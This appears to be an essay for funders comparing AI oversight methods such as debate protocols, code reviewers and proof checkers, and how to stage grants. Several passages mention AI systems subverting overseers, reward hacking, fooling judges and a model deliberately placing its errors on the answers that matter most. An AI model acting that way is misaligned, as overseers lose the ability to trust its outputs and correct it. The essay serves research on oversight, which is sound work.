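*OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of checking whether AI agents had completed 120 tasks in ordinary software. A purpose-built program that inspected the software's state afterwards agreed with human verdicts on 113 tasks. A general AI judge, working from screenshots and a record of the agent's actions, agreed on 95. The judge did worse because screenshots can hide what happened, for example by showing only part of the output in a terminal window. Two debaters arguing over the same screenshots would have lacked the same information. But somebody has to write this kind of checker for each application,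 and no program can determine whether a research strategy is good.

Google DeepMind's debate training produced a smaller gain, about 2 points of peak accuracy, though it also kept accuracy more stable. Training was also slower, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two roles, and only about half of each batch was used to train the model to solve problems.

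The argument for funding protocols because they apply to many fields also depends on their gains carrying over to each new field. Debate seems to need a critic that is better than the judge, so a funder can't measure its gain in one field and assume the same gain in others.

Both methods should be judged by the human time they require as well as by their accuracy. Buck Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that people usually picture an action so subtle that no human could ever understand it. He thinks the more central problem is that AI systems will take too many actions for people to examine each one closely, even though a person could understand any one of them with enough time. Oversight research should therefore aim for better judgments from a given amount of human time.

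Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital has ten hours of doctors' time to check 100 trial summaries. A debate adds 4 points of accuracy but takes 20 minutes per summary, so the doctors can use it on only 30 of them, and the average gain across all 100 is 1.2 points. A claim checker adds only 2 points but takes five minutes per summary, so the doctors can use it on all 100, for an average gain of 2 points.

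This doesn't always favour the quicker tool. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each example, a developer might do best with far fewer but far more expensive labels. The developer could then afford long debates with careful human judges in training, though these would still be too slow for approving an agent's actions while it waits. A funder should ask applicants how much reviewer time their method takes and whether they intend it for training or live approval.

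### Help now or help later

Much of the disagreement about debate concerns which AI systems it has to work on. Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood Research, doubts that debate and similar methods will work on arbitrarily powerful systems. He still considers them a good research direction, and he would aim them at systems of roughly human ability or somewhat above it. He is most interested in:

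- tests in which an AI system tries to subvert its overseers
- ways to catch reward hacking that people would miss
- better results on conceptual work that is hard to check, such as philosophy, strategy and safety research.

His doubts about debate are therefore no argument for spending the money on code reviewers, which don't help with conceptual work at all.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) explains why conceptual work might deserve so much weight. It considers a future in which developers have to hand nearly all safety research and strategic decisions to AI systems, possibly in a hurry. Those systems would need good judgment on open-ended questions where feedback is poor and people can't check the answers. These questions would also differ greatly from anything people could have checked during training. If this future is likely, a funder should give strategy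 much more weight than the one-fifth it has in the model.

Jan Leike shares some of Greenblatt's doubts but is more optimistic. While he led OpenAI's Superalignment team, he said there had never been good reason to expect debate to keep working indefinitely. He also didn't expect obfuscated arguments to become a big obstacle for a while on some of the tasks he cared about most, including alignment research. In his view, people only need to oversee AIs that do research about as well as humans, and those AIs can then work on overseeing their successors.

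His later essay *Alignment is not solved* keeps this goal but reports that Anthropic made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success, despite devoting much of its scalable oversight research to them in 2025. The team's best guess is that reasoning doesn't help much on the fuzzy tasks with known answers, which leaves oversight methods little to improve. Leike thinks automated researchers could avoid this problem by working on problems with measurable progress, trying many ideas, and repeating the most interesting results.

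In a reply to that essay, Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the debate safety case, argues that nobody can separate fuzzy judgments from the rest of research. Even a model that writes code for an experiment has to decide what to plot and which patterns to mention. Repeating the work with the same model or a close relative may repeat its mistakes. This is a serious problem for Leike's plan, and it affects both general protocols and domain-specific tools. A code reviewer can confirm that an experiment ran correctly without noticing that it measured the wrong thing. A model in a debate could point this out, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no good way to combine many pieces of evidence that share hidden errors.

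In its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team argues for working on theory first. The team says that experiments on today's models may provide too little evidence about much more capable ones, and that complete formal verification may be too hard. As a middle course, it proposes asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a system will meet a specification if its training has enough of certain resources, such as good human data and computing time. Experiments would then have to show that real training comes close enough to the conditions in the proof.

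The team also worries that results from present-day tests may not transfer. Tasks that people find easy to oversee may be unusually easy for oversight methods too, so testing on them could miss the ways a method will fail later.

Guarantees also have gaps, because they typically allow a small rate of error and a capable model might choose where its errors fall. An AI system that is wrong once in 10,000 answers would be fairly safe if the mistakes were random, but not if it chose to make them on the answers that matter most. The team said in 2025 that it was far from having a safety case of this kind.

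Google DeepMind has moved in the other direction, towards work it can use in its products. Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for working on current Gemini models:

- Current models are probably similar enough to the AI systems that will speed up AI research for safety improvements to carry over.
- Choices made now may affect what later systems are like.
- If progress is very fast, near-future Gemini models could be the ones doing the research.

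These are good reasons for a team that can change how Gemini is trained. A charity or university can't do that, so its advantage is more likely to be in work that takes years or that no product needs. Even Google DeepMind didn't choose only one, since its amplified oversight group kept working mostly on debate.

Theory is less short of money than it was. Some of the UK team's researchers, including Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, left to found Resolution, an organisation that combines theory with automated research. The funder Coefficient Giving describes its $160 million for Resolution as its largest AI safety grant ever (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*). Another charity now has to ask which theoretical work Resolution will leave undone, just as it has to ask what code review work software companies will leave undone.

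### Learning from deployment

Trębacz and colleagues argue that releasing their code reviewer outside OpenAI tested their research assumptions on unfamiliar code and gave them information about outcomes that offline grading couldn't. Using it inside the company also exposed inconsistencies in test data they had trusted. A protocol that exists only in experiments doesn't get these corrections, so early deployment gives a tool an advantage.

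The advantage is smaller than it looks, because a lab mostly learns from deployment about mistakes that somebody eventually notices. Some mistakes are also noticed too late. Bowkis and colleagues describe a case in which researchers wrongly conclude that a new AI system is safe. The developer might find the mistake only after deploying the system, and by then the system could already have done catastrophic harm.

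A lab can also deploy a general protocol. For instance, it could add an opposing critic to a product that writes research reports, then record how often users change their minds and whether later evidence proves them right. A lab that wants feedback on debate could start with such a product in a field where many mistakes become apparent within weeks.

### One flaw in every field

If a lab uses the same debate protocol in every domain, a trick that fools the judge may work in all of them. Long-winded critics could fool a judge like the one in Google DeepMind's early runs whether the subject was maths, medicine or software, while a flaw in a tool built only for code would affect only code.

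Suppose a lab oversees four fields, and each oversight method has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. With one shared protocol, there is a 10% chance that oversight fails in all four fields at once. With four unrelated tools, that chance is 0.01%. The expected number of fields with failed oversight is 0.4 either way, so the main benefit of separate tools is that oversight is less likely to fail in every field at once.

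Real tools are unlikely to be unrelated, however. A code reviewer and a claim checker could share a flaw if they are built on the same model, or on two accurate models that make similar mistakes. A proof checker offers much better protection because its kernel doesn't use a language model. Sharing a protocol also makes repairs easier. Any field using the same kind of debate could adopt Google DeepMind's limit on the length of critiques, though the right limit might vary. A funder worried about tools failing at the same time should look for methods that work in different ways, whether or not they are specialised.

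### Mixed designs

A lab can also give a general protocol specialised sources of evidence. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tried this, and their results suggest that the evidence accounts for much of the benefit.

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested a small cooperative version on code. One AI agent writes a program, a second reviews it, and a third criticises the review. The reviewer and critic exchange messages, and the first agent changes the program only once they agree. This method solved 87% of 105 programming problems, compared with 77% for an agent working without review and 82% for a five-agent system whose reviewers did not communicate.

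The same method did badly when Qiu and Gill measured the reviews themselves. They compared the AI comments on 100 real code changes with those of the original human reviewers and scored each method by F1.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Reviewer and critic, first version | 0.457 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Five-agent system | 0.501 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| Reviewer and critic, with rules about evidence | 0.533 |

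In one failure, the critic pointed out a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it confidently without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill then rewrote the instructions. The critic now had to say whether it could cite code that contradicted the review or only had a concern. The reviewer had to answer any concern by citing code that confirmed or refuted the bug.

These rules turned the worst method into the best, without adding agents or training. The true improvement may be smaller, since Qiu and Gill wrote the rules after studying failures on the same benchmark. Still, the rules cost almost nothing to try, and other fields could copy them. For example, a rule could require the critic of a drug summary to cite a passage in the trial report.

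*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave two debaters different ways to look up facts. One searched a collection of Wikipedia articles, the other searched the live web, and both could search again after reading the other's argument. In the best cases across four sets of factual claims, the system was 5.5% more accurate than a debate system that retrieved its documents once at the start, and 35.5% more accurate than an earlier debate system without that retrieval step. Because both comparisons are with other debate systems, they show that good sources help debaters, but not that two debaters do better than one model with the same sources.

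*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the COVID-19 study, comes closer to testing the value of an opponent, because the debaters and the lone consultant all had reference sources and cited them. People reached 70.1% accuracy after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy, so citations alone didn't protect them from a one-sided case. Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views about COVID-19. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

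A developer can also give the tools to the judge. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a judge to write and run code while it compares answers. This helps only where running code can settle a question about the answers.

Even software projects may lack good tests. Guo and colleagues built a review system for that situation, which kept an AI-written test only if the original, unfixed program failed it. This removes tests unrelated to the bug. The system tended to reject good fixes written by GPT-5.4, and the same problem appeared with fixes written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of these wrong rejections came after the automatic checks were inconclusive and a weak AI reviewer had to decide.

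For the cases that remain, Pfau's follow-up to a recent debate experiment suggests a cheap improvement: averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques. This helped a lot, while searching for the single most damaging critique added little in most settings. A developer could therefore try averaging before paying for adversarial training.

Designs that combine protocols and tools make the choice between them less stark. A funder could pay once for shared software that runs the debate, requires citations and records the verdicts. Each field would need its own source of evidence, such as a test runner for code, a database of trials for medicine or Lean for mathematics. Strategy would probably benefit least, because it has no equivalent source of evidence.

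### How to stage the spending

The largest uncertainty is whether a gain in one domain carries over to another, so a funder should pay for a cheap transfer test before each expansion. Suppose a team has shown that debate helps people judge code and now wants $5 million to extend it to drug trials. The funder could first pay for a test in which doctors answer questions with known answers about drug trials. Separate groups would get no help, a single critique or a full debate. Before seeing the results, the funder would decide how large a gain justifies the full grant.

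The test should measure how accurate the doctors are when the AI system is wrong, and how long each judgment takes. It should also include some cases where the AI system is trying to mislead them, which is the kind of test Greenblatt wants. The same design works for a domain-specific tool, such as a claim checker built for medicine that a team wants to extend to law.

Cheap tests often miss small gains, however. If unaided doctors are right about 70% of the time and each group makes 200 independent judgments, chance alone can produce a difference of nine points. Detecting a 4-point gain reliably takes about 2,000 judgments per group. At ten minutes each and $150 an hour, two groups would cost about $100,000, plus the cost of writing the questions. It makes sense to run thousands of cheap trials with AI judges first, drop the methods that show no promise, and then pay people to judge the rest.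 The human trials are still needed because human and AI judges can respond differently to the same debate.

Even an unreliable test can save a lot of money. Suppose the method has a 30% chance of carrying over, and the test costs $200,000. The test passes 90% of methods that carry over, but also 20% of those that don't.

| Approach | Average spending per method | Chance of a successful expansion | Spending per success |
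|---|---|---|---|
| Fund every expansion | $5 million | 30% | $16.7 million |
| Test first | $2.25 million | 27% | $8.3 million |

These numbers are also invented, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of values, as long as the test is much cheaper than the expansion and failure is fairly likely.

Funders already make some large grants in stages. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Those conditions suit a young organisation whose main early risk may be growing too slowly. A funder paying to extend a protocol to new fields could similarly make part of the grant depend on results.

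Theoretical work needs a different kind of checkpoint, because judges' scores can't settle whether a proof holds. But researchers can test the proof's assumptions in the field where someone hopes to use it. The UK team's list of open problems includes measuring whether small errors upset real arguments and whether obfuscated arguments occur in practice. Before paying to use prover-estimator debate on drug trials, a funder could ask for a few dozen real arguments about trials and a count of how many still hold when one part contains a small mistake.
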